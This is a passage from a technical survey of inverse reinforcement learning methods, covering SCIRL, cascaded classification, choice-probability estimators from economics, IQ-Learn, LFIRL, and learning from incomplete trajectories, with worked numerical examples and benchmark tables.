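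Klein's doctoral thesis, *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse* (2013), compared the data needed to estimate μ with the data needed to plan. It used a loop like Abbeel and Ng's to balance an inverted pendulum. In one version, the planner and LSTD-μ both learned from the same record of random actions. In the other, accurate simulations replaced LSTD-μ. Over 100 repeats of the experiment, a longer record improved both versions at the same rate. By the time there was enough data to plan well, LSTD-μ already had enough to estimate μ, so repeated planning was the bottleneck.

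Rollouts are simpler but take many runs. The observer puts the agent in a recorded state, forces a first action, lets the agent continue, and averages the discounted features over several such runs. With 400 recorded states, five actions and ten runs for each pair of state and action, the observer needs 20,000 runs. The observer can do this with a program in a simulator, but not with a driver on a real road.

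### Guessing the outcome of other actions

When the observer has only the agent's own transitions, Klein and colleagues fill in the outcomes of other actions with a heuristic:

μ(s, other action) = γμ(s, agent's action).

It assumes that a wrong action wastes one step, during which no features accumulate, and that the agent then carries on as it would have done. Klein gives the example of a driving-school car with two sets of controls. A prankster in the passenger seat briefly jogs the wheel, and the expert driver corrects the course and loses only a moment. The thesis notes that the assumption doesn't hold when the slightest deviation leads to a failure that the agent can't undo.

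In the two-place world, the heuristic is nearly right about A. Staying there for one step only delays the agent, as the heuristic assumes. The exact value is (1.9, 8.1), and the heuristic gives (0.9, 8.1) because it leaves out the 1 for the extra step in A. For switching in B, the exact value is (0.9, 9.1) and the heuristic gives (0, 9).

These omissions change which rewards the classifier accepts. With the exact μ, it requires θ_B to be above θ_A. With the heuristic, it requires only that 0.1θ_A + 0.9θ_B and θ_B both be positive. The rewards θ_A = 2 and θ_B = 1 meet both of the heuristic's conditions, although an agent with those rewards should stay in A rather than go to B. The heuristic accepts them because it leaves out the reward of 2 that the agent would earn by waiting in A.

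The result is correct here because of the penalty on large weights. Of all the rewards that give the agent's actions a margin of 1, the one with the smallest sum of squares is (0.12, 1.10), which puts B above A.

The example also shows what the heuristic does in general. Every alternative now has the same score, γ times the score of the agent's action, so each term of the loss becomes

max( 0, 1 − (1 − γ) θ·μ(s_i, a_i) ).

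With γ = 0.9, this is zero when the agent's future from s_i is worth at least 10. The classifier now looks for small weights that give the agent's own future a high enough value from every recorded state, without comparing what different actions lead to. Rewards of 1 for both A and B would also give high enough values, and SCIRL rejects them only because their sum of squares is larger.

When the features depend only on the state, the agent's actions drop out of the calculation, so an observer can infer the same reward from the states alone. MaxEnt IRL can also do without the actions, but it needs the dynamics.

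The disadvantage is that the weights now depend only on where the agent went. They are always a sum of the recorded feature expectations, each multiplied by a number that is zero or positive. If the features are never negative, the weights can't be either, so SCIRL with this heuristic can't infer that an agent dislikes anything. Suppose the agent could also have gone to a third place, C, but never did. SCIRL then gives A a reward of 0.12 and C a reward of 0 because the agent happened to start in A, though the agent may prefer C.

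### Loose transitions and ordered runs

An earlier workshop paper by Klein, Piot and colleagues (2012), *Structured Classification for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, says that the approach doesn't need complete trajectories, a simulator, the transition probabilities, repeated planning, or the agent's policy throughout the state space. It says that a small number of single transitions is enough, which is true for one way of estimating μ but not for the simplest one.

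An observer who has only single transitions can estimate μ by temporal-difference learning. For the agent's own actions alone, the equation for μ reduces to μ(s) = φ(s) + γμ(s′), which requires only pairs of successive states. In the two-place world, the transition (B, stay, B) gives μ(B) = (0, 1) + 0.9μ(B), so μ(B) = (0, 10). The transition (A, switch, B) then gives μ(A) = (1, 9). These two observations are enough for exact values, whatever their order and however far apart in time. In a larger world, some transitions will lead to states from which the observer has seen no further step, and the estimates for those states depend on how well the chosen functions generalise from other states.

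The simplest method instead needs an ordered run. It adds up the discounted features from each state to the end of the run, without solving any equations. But a short run leaves out most of the future. From the run A, B, B, the method estimates μ(A) as (1, 1.71) instead of (1, 9), and μ for the final B as (0, 1) instead of (0, 10). Klein warns that the estimates get worse towards the end of a run, and that a single run makes them noisy when the dynamics are random.

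The end of the recording can also distort the reward. Suppose the agent passes through a series of different places, each with its own feature, until the observer stops recording. With γ = 0.9, the heuristic and a light penalty on the weights, SCIRL gives the last recorded place a reward of 10 and every earlier place a reward of 1. The final state has no recorded future, so its own reward has to account for its whole value of 10. This helps if the recording ends because the agent has reached its goal. If it ends because the observer lost sight of the agent, SCIRL puts the goal where the agent was last seen.

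### The highway test

Klein and colleagues tested the ordered-run version with the heuristic in a driving simulator. The car travelled on a busy three-lane highway and could move left or right, accelerate, brake or keep its speed. The agent's true reward favoured speed and penalised leaving the road and, more heavily, collisions. The 729 features covered every combination of the car's horizontal position, the position of the nearest other car and three speeds, so they did not indicate which situations were good.

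The record consisted of n runs of n steps, each starting from a random state, with n between 3 and 20, so SCIRL had between 9 and 400 transitions. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. They scored each reward by how well the best policy for it performed under the true reward, averaged over all states.

With about 100 transitions, SCIRL's reward led to nearly the same performance as the agent's own policy. SCIRL also matched the projection method (a version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm), which had the exact model of the simulator. One run of SCIRL with 400 transitions was about 100 times faster than 70 iterations of the projection method, each of which had to solve the MDP. An ordinary classifier trained on the same data did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

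This last comparison makes SCIRL look somewhat better than it is. The ordinary classifier used the same kind of features, which treat every situation as unrelated to the others, so it had no basis for choosing actions in situations missing from the record. SCIRL's reward went to a planner, which could compute actions for those situations because it was given the dynamics. The random starting states also spread the record over much more of the world than an observer of ordinary driving would see.

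SCIRL did surprisingly well with a heuristic that can't produce a penalty. The inferred reward for a collision could be no lower than zero, whereas the true reward penalized collisions. But for a planner to avoid collisions, they only have to be worth less than the situations in which the agent spends its time. The test shows that the inferred reward was good enough to reproduce the driving, though it doesn't show that it resembled the true reward.

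Klein's thesis also compares SCIRL with RelEnt IRL on the mountain car, the hill-climbing task that Ng and Russell used. The demonstrations began on the left-hand slope and never showed the car near the goal but moving away from it. RelEnt IRL also received 1,000 random trajectories of five steps. With only 30 recorded steps, typically less than one complete run, SCIRL's reward led to better driving than RelEnt IRL or an ordinary classifier achieved with up to 300. On the highway, RelEnt IRL received 100 random walks of ten steps and came much closer to SCIRL, but remained slightly behind. SCIRL inferred the reward without the random data in both tests, but on the mountain car, the planner that used this reward learned from the same random trajectories that RelEnt IRL received.

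### Splitting the work between a classifier and a regression

SCIRL has to estimate μ before it can train its classifier. Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, reverse the order. Their method first trains an ordinary classifier on the agent's actions and treats its scores, q(s, a), as if they were action values. Rearranging the definition of an action value then turns each recorded transition into an estimate of the reward:

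r = q(s, a) − γ max_a′ q(s′, a′).

A regression then fits a reward function to these estimates. The classifier doesn't need linear scores, and any standard regression method will work. If the observer has only the agent's data, the method gives each action the agent didn't take in a recorded state a reward 1 lower than the lowest estimate.

This flexibility can produce a reward that merely restates the policy. Suppose the classifier in the two-place world gives a score of 1 to the agent's action and 0 to the other. The estimated reward is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for switching in A and for staying in B, and −0.9 for the other two actions, whether the observer has seen their outcomes or uses the heuristic. These rewards depend on whether an action matches the agent's choice, not on the place itself. If "switch" no longer moved the agent, a planner with these rewards would keep choosing it in A forever,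 as a cloned policy would.

In Klein's thesis tests, the cascaded method did slightly better than SCIRL. On the mountain car, it was clearly ahead with ten recorded steps, but the two methods were statistically indistinguishable with 30 or more. On the highway, it had a small but statistically significant lead with 49 or more transitions.

### Whether the reward is worth estimating

If the classifier can already predict the agent's actions, an observer may not need the reward. Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2013), in *Learning from Demonstrations*, compared SCIRL and RelEnt IRL with a plain classifier. They prove that a copy with classification error ε_c loses at most 2ε_c R_max/(1 − γ)² compared with the agent, if the training data come from the states the agent occupies in the long run. With the same numbers as before, the loss is at most 10. SCIRL's bound is similar at best, and the concentration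 coefficient can make it much larger. However, the classifier's bound applies to the agent's true reward, while SCIRL's applies to the reward it has inferred.

The experiments gave a less one-sided answer. Piot and colleagues generated 100 random worlds with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions, and recorded one run of 50 to 500 steps at a time. They tried three kinds of true reward:

- When every combination of state and action had its own random reward, the classifier did better than both IRL methods as the data increased. Such a reward has hundreds of separate values to infer, and the best action depends mostly on its immediate reward.
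- When only a few combinations had a reward, the IRL methods improved and the classifier got slightly worse.
- When the reward depended only on the state, the IRL methods were clearly better, because a wrong action could take the agent off the path to the states that mattered.

Piot and colleagues then changed the transition probabilities in each world while keeping the same possible next states. When rewards were sparse or depended only on the state, IRL methods with enough data did better than even a perfect copy of the agent's original policy. When each action had its own reward, copying was still better. These results, obtained with a planner that knew the dynamics exactly, support the usual argument that a reward is more useful than a policy when the environment changes, but only for some kinds of reward.

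### Inconsistent agents and unsuitable features

SCIRL assumes a deterministic agent, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) call this a limitation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. They also object that methods that use heuristics to fill in missing outcomes tend to generalise wrongly.

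The algorithm will still run on an inconsistent agent's record, but the reward it returns doesn't reflect how consistent the agent is. Suppose the agent in the two-place world chooses B on 80% of its moves, wherever it is, and the observer knows μ exactly. The difference in scores between going to B and going to A is again 0.9(θ_B − θ_A). A positive difference fits 80% of the record, and a negative one fits the rest. With a light penalty on the weights, the algorithm fits the majority and returns the reward (−0.56, 0.56), the same as for an agent that always chooses B. It also returns this reward if the agent chooses B on 60% of its moves, but at 40% the signs reverse.

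SCIRL also doesn't learn from the pattern of the agent's mistakes. In the earlier example with place C, MaxEnt IRL ranked A above C because the agent landed in A by mistake more often. SCIRL with the exact μ and a light penalty gives A and C the same reward.

The reward must also be linear in features that the observer chooses in advance. On the highway, 729 features were enough to describe every situation, but a robot's camera image has far too many possible values for that. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, 2019) uses a neural network to estimate feature expectations from a fixed record of the agent's behaviour, without a model or further experience. The intended uses include health care and finance, where accurate simulators may not exist and trying out new policies is costly. The network can estimate these expectations for more complicated worlds,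 but the record still lacks the outcomes of actions the agent never took.

### Planning with the inferred reward

As with RelEnt IRL, acting on SCIRL's reward, or using it to predict behaviour in a new situation, requires solving the forward problem once. Most of the tests understate this difficulty because they gave the planner the dynamics or a separate record of random actions.

Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014), in *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning*, ran SCIRL and RelEnt IRL on the highway without that help, using only five runs of the agent. To turn the inferred rewards into policies, they used least-squares policy iteration, which plans from recorded transitions instead of a model. It failed to converge because the agent's runs contained too few examples of actions that the agent would not take, and the resulting policies were poor. When they added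 100 random ten-step trajectories, the planner worked and SCIRL did well again.

The same paper proposes RCAL, which avoids this last step of planning with the reward by outputting a policy. RCAL trains a classifier on the agent's actions and calculates the reward that its scores imply, using the same formula as the cascaded method. It penalises scores whose implied rewards are far from zero, on the assumption that the true reward is zero in most situations. With the agent's data alone, RCAL did better on the highway than a plain classifier and far better than the policies from SCIRL's rewards. With the random trajectories added, RCAL and SCIRL performed about equally, although RCAL needed fewer demonstrations to reach its best performance.

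An observer who only wants to know which situations the agent values can stop once SCIRL has produced its reward weights. To predict what the agent would do if a road on its usual route were closed, the observer also needs to know where the other roads lead, and the usual route doesn't show that.

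## Later ways to avoid the repeated solving, and what they need instead

RelEnt IRL and SCIRL removed the inner loop in 2011 and 2012, but economists had already done so in 1993. In place of repeated planning, the economists' method and several newer ones need a good estimate of the agent's policy in states it rarely visits, a record of actions it rarely takes, or a simulator that the observer can run at will, depending on the method.

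### The same loop in economics

Economists infer people's preferences to predict how they would respond to changes that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so economists estimated what car owners wanted and computed how they would behave under other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher petrol tax, could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

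Rust developed the standard method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, for a 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. It has the same kind of inner loop as MaxEnt IRL, and Sanghvi and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, its search follows the same gradient as the causal-entropy version. The inner loop usually uses policy iteration, which needs only a few rounds, but each round takes about a trillion operations when there are 10,000 states.

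In 2012, Su and Judd proposed treating the action values as extra unknowns. A single optimiser then searches for the rewards and the action values together, constrained by the equations that link them. Su and Judd reported a large gain in speed, but according to Rawat and Rust, this was because they compared their method with a slow version of the inner loop. With policy iteration in the inner loop, the two methods take about the same time.

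### Estimating the policy first

Hotz and Miller's 1993 method starts from the agent's observed choices. In the MaxEnt model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), so

ln( π(a | s) / π(a′ | s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′).

An observer who has counted the agent's choices already knows the left-hand side. In the two-move example, the agent goes to B on 80% of its moves, so the left-hand side is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. MaxEnt IRL took a dozen gradient steps to approach this value for θ_B. The counts give θ_B directly here because the agent can reach either place from either place. Going to B now doesn't affect its later options, so the difference in action values is just the difference in reward.

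Most choices do affect later ones. Suppose that B has no way out and θ_B is still ln 4. The agent now goes to B on 76% of its first moves and, if it is still in A, on 80% of its second moves. The log ratio for the first move is 1.163. This is the difference between the value of going to B, which is 2θ_B, and V(A), the value of being in A with one move left. MaxEnt IRL would calculate V(A) as ln(1 + exp(θ_B)) and have to recalculate it for every candidate. Hotz and Miller's method uses the observed second moves instead:

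V(A) = 0.8θ_B − 0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.8θ_B + 0.500.

The 0.500 comes from the hidden random amount that economists include in the agent's reward for each action. The agent tends to choose an action when that action's random amount is high, and the random amount of a chosen action averages −ln π(a | s). The observer then solves one linear equation, 1.163 = 2θ_B − (0.8θ_B + 0.500), and gets θ_B = 1.386, or ln 4.

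In a larger world, the same step is a policy evaluation. The value of each state is

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s) − ln π(a | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

with the observed choice probabilities as π. These equations are linear in V and in the reward. With K features, Rawat and Rust count K + 1 systems of linear equations, each of which the observer solves once: one for each feature and one for the −ln π terms.

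Solving for the features gives the same feature expectations, μ(s, a), that SCIRL gives to its classifier. But Hotz and Miller's method adds the −ln π terms and turns the scores θ·μ(s, a) into probabilities, so its answer, unlike SCIRL's, depends on how consistent the agent is. In the two-move example, it estimates θ_B as 0.41 for an agent that chooses B on 60% of its moves and 1.39 for one that chooses B on 80%.

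### Faster computation, but more data

Sharma, Kitani and Groeger (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Choice Probabilities*, brought the method into IRL. They count how often the agent takes each action in each state, then invert one matrix that depends on these frequencies and the known dynamics but not on the reward. For each new candidate reward, multiplying by this matrix gives the values of all the states. Sanghvi and colleagues later tested the method against the causal-entropy version of MaxEnt IRL. The table gives some of the training times from both papers, in seconds:

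| Test | States | MaxEnt IRL | Choice probabilities | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (Sharma and colleagues) | 1,024 | 584 | 271 | 2× |
| Grid (Sharma and colleagues) | 16,384 | 15,062 | 3,119 | 5× |
| Objectworld (Sharma and colleagues) | 1,024 | 9,116 | 1,580 | 6× |
| Mountain car (Sanghvi and colleagues) | 10,000 | 4,196 | 194 | 22× |
| Objectworld (Sanghvi and colleagues) | 4,096 | 10,699 | 104 | 103× |

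Objectworld is a grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward depends on the distance to objects of two colours, and the other colours are distractions. The speed-ups in the later paper are probably larger because Sanghvi and colleagues compute in advance how often each state follows each state-action pair, whereas Sharma and colleagues still run a forward pass through the world for every candidate reward.

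The speed advantage also grows with the discount factor, γ. Sharma and colleagues found that MaxEnt IRL's running time rose almost exponentially as γ increased, because value iteration needed more sweeps, while their own method's running time hardly changed.

The matrix is hard to store in very large worlds. For a road network of 300,000 segments, it would have 90 billion entries. With a linear reward, the observer can avoid this problem by solving the K + 1 systems without storing the whole inverse. A neural-network reward has no fixed list of features, so the observer can't do the same.

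However, the newer method needs more data, because it relies on the agent's choice probabilities in each state, while MaxEnt IRL uses only the average feature counts. On Objectworld, MaxEnt IRL matched the agent's performance with about 20 trajectories, while Sharma and colleagues' method needed about 40. Sanghvi and colleagues found the same pattern in a world with three features, which marked paths, obstacles and the goal. A few trajectories were enough to estimate how often the agent met an obstacle, but not what it would do in each state. On the mountain car, where every state had its own feature, all the methods, including MaxEnt IRL, needed about 400 trajectories.

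### States that the agent seldom visits

In the version of the example where B has no exit, the observer has little data on second moves from A. Only 24% of runs include one, so 20 runs would contain about five. If the agent went to B on three of those five moves, the observer would estimate the probability of that move as 60% instead of 80%. Even if the observed frequency of first moves were correct, the equation for the first move would then give θ_B = 1.31 instead of 1.39.

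The error in θ_B is small because the agent's own policy already maximises the value, including the random part, so a slightly different policy has nearly the same value. The observer can also correct the estimate of 1.31, which implies that the agent goes to B on 79% of second moves. Using 79% in place of 60% gives a new θ_B of 1.386.

Aguirregabiria and Mira published this correction in 2002 as nested pseudo-likelihood. It swaps the two loops, so the observer fits the reward completely, improves the policy estimate once, and repeats. Sanghvi and colleagues report that it usually takes fewer than ten rounds, and that it converges to the nested fixed-point answer if the first policy estimate is close enough. On the largest Objectworld in the table, it took 341 seconds, about three times as long as the uncorrected method but far less time than MaxEnt IRL. In a large world, however, the observer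 may have no data for thousands of states, so its first policy estimate for those states is a guess.

An assumption about the form of the policy can fill these gaps. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) studies systems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the control, and the agent minimises a quadratic cost. The best control is then a fixed multiple of the state, so a short record reveals the policy even in states the agent never entered.

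For example, suppose an agent moves directly towards a target and halves its distance x at every step. Its cost per step is qx² + u², where u is the size of its move, and its total future cost is px² for some number p. The observer can find q without planning by solving two linear equations. Halving the distance is optimal only if 0.5(1 + p) = p, so p = 1. The total future cost must also equal the cost of this step plus the future cost from the next position, so p = q + 0.25 + 0.25p and q = 0.5.

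For systems with more dimensions, Nguyen and Dao solve the corresponding conditions as a convex problem instead of alternating between policies and values. When the dynamics are unknown, another version of their method estimates what it needs from recorded inputs and states of a second system that the observer controls. The observer chose the weight of 1 on u² in the example, and even with that weight fixed, systems with several dimensions often allow infinitely many costs. The method does not suit a driver choosing between routes, because neither the dynamics nor the costs have the form it requires.

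### What the choice probabilities leave open

An observer also can't infer the overall level of the action values in a state from choice frequencies. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of observations. In the two-place world, the policy consists of two independent probabilities, one for each place, but a reward that depends on both place and action has four unknown values. The example avoided this problem by letting the reward depend only on the place and setting θ_A to 0.

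To identify a single set of rewards, economists often choose an "anchor action" in each state and assume its reward is known. In a model of shopping, for instance, buying nothing might have a reward of zero. The other rewards then follow exactly from the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the inferred rewards can fit the observed behaviour perfectly but give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

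Economists are still making the computation faster. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop by rewriting the value equations, runs up to 1,000 times faster, and allows neural-network rewards. Kang also describes methods that estimate values directly from recorded transitions, without first estimating the dynamics. But these methods can diverge when they combine approximate value functions, value estimates based on other estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being evaluated.

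### Keeping the loop but doing less in it

For continuous or very large worlds, several methods still train a policy by reinforcement learning but reduce how much training each new reward requires.

Zeng and colleagues published maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL) in 2022. According to *Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy by one step and adjusting the reward, and it has a proof of convergence. With linear rewards, it solves the same problem as MaxEnt IRL.

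Updating the reward and the policy together risks adjusting the reward in response to an out-of-date policy. In the original two-move example, suppose the log ratio of the learner's choices moves halfway towards the current θ_B in each round. Starting from zero and taking the same gradient steps as before, θ_B rises to 1.52 after six rounds because the learner still visits B too rarely, then falls back towards 1.39. In harder problems, the two learning rates need more careful tuning.

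Another approach makes it easier for the learner to find a good policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy et al., 2023) describes ordinary IRL as an inefficient way of solving a game. One player chooses a policy, and the other looks for a reward under which the observed agent does better than that policy. The first player can waste a lot of time exploring, even though the demonstrations show which states are worth reaching. Swamy and colleagues therefore restart the learner in states that the agent visited.

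To see why this helps, suppose a task takes 40 moves, each with one right and one wrong option, and any wrong move ends the run without a reward. A learner that acts at random will almost never succeed. If it can instead start from the agent's last state before success, it needs at most two trials to find the right move. It can then start one state earlier and repeat this until it reaches the beginning of the task, so 80 short trials are enough.

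Swamy and colleagues say that such resets can speed up any method that matches reward features and uses reinforcement learning, including MaxEnt IRL. But as with SCIRL's rollouts, the observer needs a simulator or a laboratory robot that can start from the agent's exact situation.

*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) uses the agent's data without resets. It adds the agent's transitions to the learner's replay buffer, the stored experience the learner trains on. It also uses the agent's next action when estimating the value of a state the agent visited. With these changes, the learner reached the agent's performance significantly faster on MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The learner still has to act in the environment, and the observer needs the agent's actions as well as its states.

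"Efficient Hypergradient Descent", from August 2026, keeps the full inner solve but aims for a better reward update after each one. Changing the reward changes the best policy, which changes how well the policy fits the record. To calculate this effect, the algorithm needs the curvature of the inner problem, a matrix with a row and a column for every policy parameter. The paper proves that, at the inner optimum, this matrix is proportional to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. The algorithm can estimate the Fisher information from the policy's own trajectories.

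For a policy with 10,000 parameters, the full matrix has 100 million entries. The algorithm instead keeps a compressed version, called a sketch. A sketch with 64 rows would have 640,000 entries. In the experiments, sketches of this size worked slightly better than the full matrix.

The researchers compared the method with ML-IRL on two tasks, training each for 24 hours. On a continuous control task with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the new method closely matched ML-IRL's progress with about a tenth as many reward updates. A policy trained from scratch on its final reward scored −28.6, against −25.4 for ML-IRL, −23.2 for the agent and about −10,800 for random actions. The new method's reward ranked trajectories more accurately than ML-IRL's (rank correlation with the true reward of 0.97 against 0.91). On CartPole, both rewards led to the maximum score, and ML-IRL's reward ranked trajectories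 slightly better.

The new method needs fewer updates but has not clearly reduced total time, because each update still includes a full solve. It also needs new trajectories after every update, so an observer without a simulator can't use it. The proof also assumes an exact inner solution, which reinforcement learning rarely finds.

### Reading the reward off the action values

The other main approach is to learn the action values directly and work out the reward afterwards. *IQ-Learn* (2021) relies on the fact that, for a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one soft action-value function, and vice versa. The reward follows from the equation

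r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The learner can therefore search over Q instead of the reward. It doesn't need planning to find the best policy for each candidate Q, because the policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(Q).

In the original two-move example, the first-move action values are ln 20 for going to B and ln 5 for staying in A. With one move left, either place has a future value of ln 5. Subtracting this from the action values gives rewards of ln 4 for B and 0 for A, as before.

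First-move action values of ln 4 and 0 would predict the same choices. Subtracting ln 5 from both gives −0.22 and −1.61, the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2, so the "reward" only restates the policy. Requiring the reward to depend only on the place would rule this out. A neural network that can give any reward to any action needs some other restriction, such as a penalty on large rewards.

As with SCIRL, the observer also needs more data, or has to trust the network to generalise, for actions that the agent didn't take.

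*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, from September 2026, applies a similar idea to continuous actions and trains each part only once. Its method, LFIRL, begins with a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into actions like the agent's. In doing so, it learns which small changes would make an action more typical of the agent. If the agent follows the MaxEnt model, the same changes also increase the action's value.

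For example, suppose a driver's speeds on a road follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Up to a constant, the log-probability of speed a is −(a − 50)²/50, so driving at 60 has an action value 2 lower than driving at 50. This is the continuous version of comparing how often the agent chose B and A.

LFIRL has three stages:

1. Train a network for Q so that its slopes match those of the diffusion policy, and so that recorded actions score higher than slightly altered ones. Then estimate V from Q.
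2. Add a correction for each state, since the slopes don't fix the overall level of Q there. The algorithm favours corrections that keep the implied rewards small, and it requires a value of zero once a task has ended.
3. Calculate the reward implied by each recorded transition, Q(s, a) − γV(s′), and train a reward network on the results.

The researchers tested it on three mazes and three simulated manipulation tasks: operating kitchen appliances, pushing a T-shaped block into place, and turning a pen in a robot hand. All the methods had the same budget of steps. The table gives the training times in hours, including the time LFIRL needed to train its diffusion policy:

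| Task | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | Fastest earlier method | LFIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 9.8 | 6.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Medium maze | 13.8 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Large maze | 13.3 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Kitchen | 18.4 | 13.7 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Block | 9.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Pen | 18.5 | 14.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |

LFIRL was about two to three times as fast as the fastest earlier method on each task. Its rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true ones, at 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

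A high correlation did not always lead to good behaviour. The correlation was about the same for the small maze (0.83) and the large one (0.84), but a new policy trained on the inferred reward reached the goal in 98% of runs in the small maze and only 31% in the large one. Part of the difference may be because a large maze is harder to learn to navigate, even with a good reward.

LFIRL needs dense demonstrations, and its performance fell with only half or a quarter of them. The mazes had 2,000 demonstrations each, though the kitchen had only 19. Like RelEnt IRL, LFIRL also needs a second set of trajectories from a reference policy, and its reward depends on which reference the observer picks. Changing the reference from uniform to bell-shaped raised the score from about 3,400 to 3,900 in a simulated hopping task but lowered it from 285 to 208 in a swimming task.

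Its success also depends on settings such as the margin by which recorded actions must beat altered ones. In the small maze, halving this margin reduced the success rate from 98% to 57%, and doubling it reduced the rate to 61%. Testing the resulting policies in the maze showed which margin worked, but someone watching an unfamiliar agent would have no such test.

### Whether the loop is still the main obstacle

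For small worlds with known dynamics, repeated solving is no longer the main obstacle. On the mountain car, Sanghvi and colleagues reduced the computation from 70 minutes to just over three, but the observer still had to record about 400 trajectories. The time saved probably matters little to an observer who can collect that much data.

In continuous tasks, the loop still takes hours, but removing or shortening it doesn't guarantee speed. In five of the six LFIRL tests, the fastest earlier method was adversarial. Adversarial methods have the kind of loop that ML-IRL and IQ-Learn were meant to simplify, yet they finished several times faster than those two. These times are for the same number of steps, not the same quality of result.

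Losing access to the environment harmed the inferred reward more. In the LFIRL tests, the offline version of ML-IRL, which learns from fixed data, ran about two to five times as fast as the ordinary version. But its rewards had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary version. Repeated solving remains a serious obstacle mainly in very large worlds, such as the global road network, where even one exact solution takes a lot of computation.

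Someone who can only watch would gain little from most of these improvements. Suppose the observed agent always goes straight to B and stays there. The choice-probability method takes the logarithm of a zero frequency, so without some correction it returns an infinite reward. IQ-Learn has no data on what happens when the agent stays in A. ML-IRL and expert resets could provide that data, but only by putting a learner in A and letting it stay.

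## Learning from incomplete observations

Even the fastest of these methods requires a complete record of what the agent did, which is seldom available. GPS units lose their signal between tall buildings, and a video of someone picking fruit doesn't show how hard the hand grips. A full trajectory meets four conditions: no steps are missing, the actions are visible, the observer knows where each run starts and ends, and every recorded state is the one the agent was in. Depending on the method, an observer can do without some of these conditions or use other knowledge to compensate when they aren't met.

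### Which methods break, and why

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, sort IRL methods by what the observer sees of the agent. Ng and Russell's table-based program takes the policy, SCIRL takes exact states and actions, and MaxEnt IRL and RelEnt IRL take average feature counts. These inputs fail in different ways:

| Problem with the record | Ng and Russell's program | MaxEnt IRL | RelEnt IRL | SCIRL |
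|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | No policy for the unseen states | Counts too low | Counts too low | Ordered runs fail, single transitions still work |
| Missing actions | No policy, unless the dynamics reveal the actions | No harm if features describe states | No harm if features describe states | Nothing to classify, except with the heuristic |
| Unknown start or end | No harm | Wrong alternatives for comparison | Second set of paths no longer comparable | Last recorded place gets too much reward |
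| Wrong states | Wrong or contradictory policy | Biased counts | Biased counts | Right action attached to the wrong state |

Missing steps most obviously harm methods that add up features. In the two-move example, the agent starts in A and goes to B on 80% of its moves, which gives 1.6 visits to B per run and θ_B = ln 4, or 1.39. If the observer never sees where the agent is after the first move, it counts only the visits after the second, or 0.8 per run. If the observer treats this as the full count, MaxEnt IRL returns θ_B = −0.41, which makes the agent appear to avoid B when it actually likes B.

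When an observer misjudges where a run ends, joining two runs distorts the inferred reward more than splitting one. MaxEnt IRL compares the agent's path with other paths between the same two points. If the observer cuts one taxi trip in two at a traffic light, each half is still a sensible route between its own endpoints, so the inferred reward hardly changes. If the observer misses a brief stop and joins two trips, the combined route looks like a long detour, and the observer has to infer a reward that explains it. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) acknowledges this problem in its Pittsburgh taxi data, because a driver may stop to let a passenger out for no longer than at a long red light.

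The researchers also had to work out which road each taxi was on, because the GPS units took a reading every 6 to 10 seconds, with some error. They simulated many vehicles driving around the road network and kept those that best matched the readings. The "full trajectories" were therefore partly reconstructed before IRL began.

### Filling gaps with the current reward

An observer who knew the reward could estimate what happened during a gap, and an observer who knew what happened could infer the reward. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method for missing data, alternates between the two. In 2016, Bogert, Lin and colleagues, in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data*, applied it to MaxEnt IRL, using an extension of the maximum entropy principle called latent maximum entropy. Their method has three steps:

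1. Guess a reward. Use it to calculate the probability of every way of filling each gap, and average the feature counts over these possibilities.
2. Run ordinary MaxEnt IRL on the averaged counts to get a new reward.
3. Repeat with the new reward until it stops changing.

If the record is "A, unseen, B" and the current θ_B is ln 4, the path A, A, B has weight 4 and the path A, B, B has weight 16, so their probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The record therefore counts as 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 visits to B.

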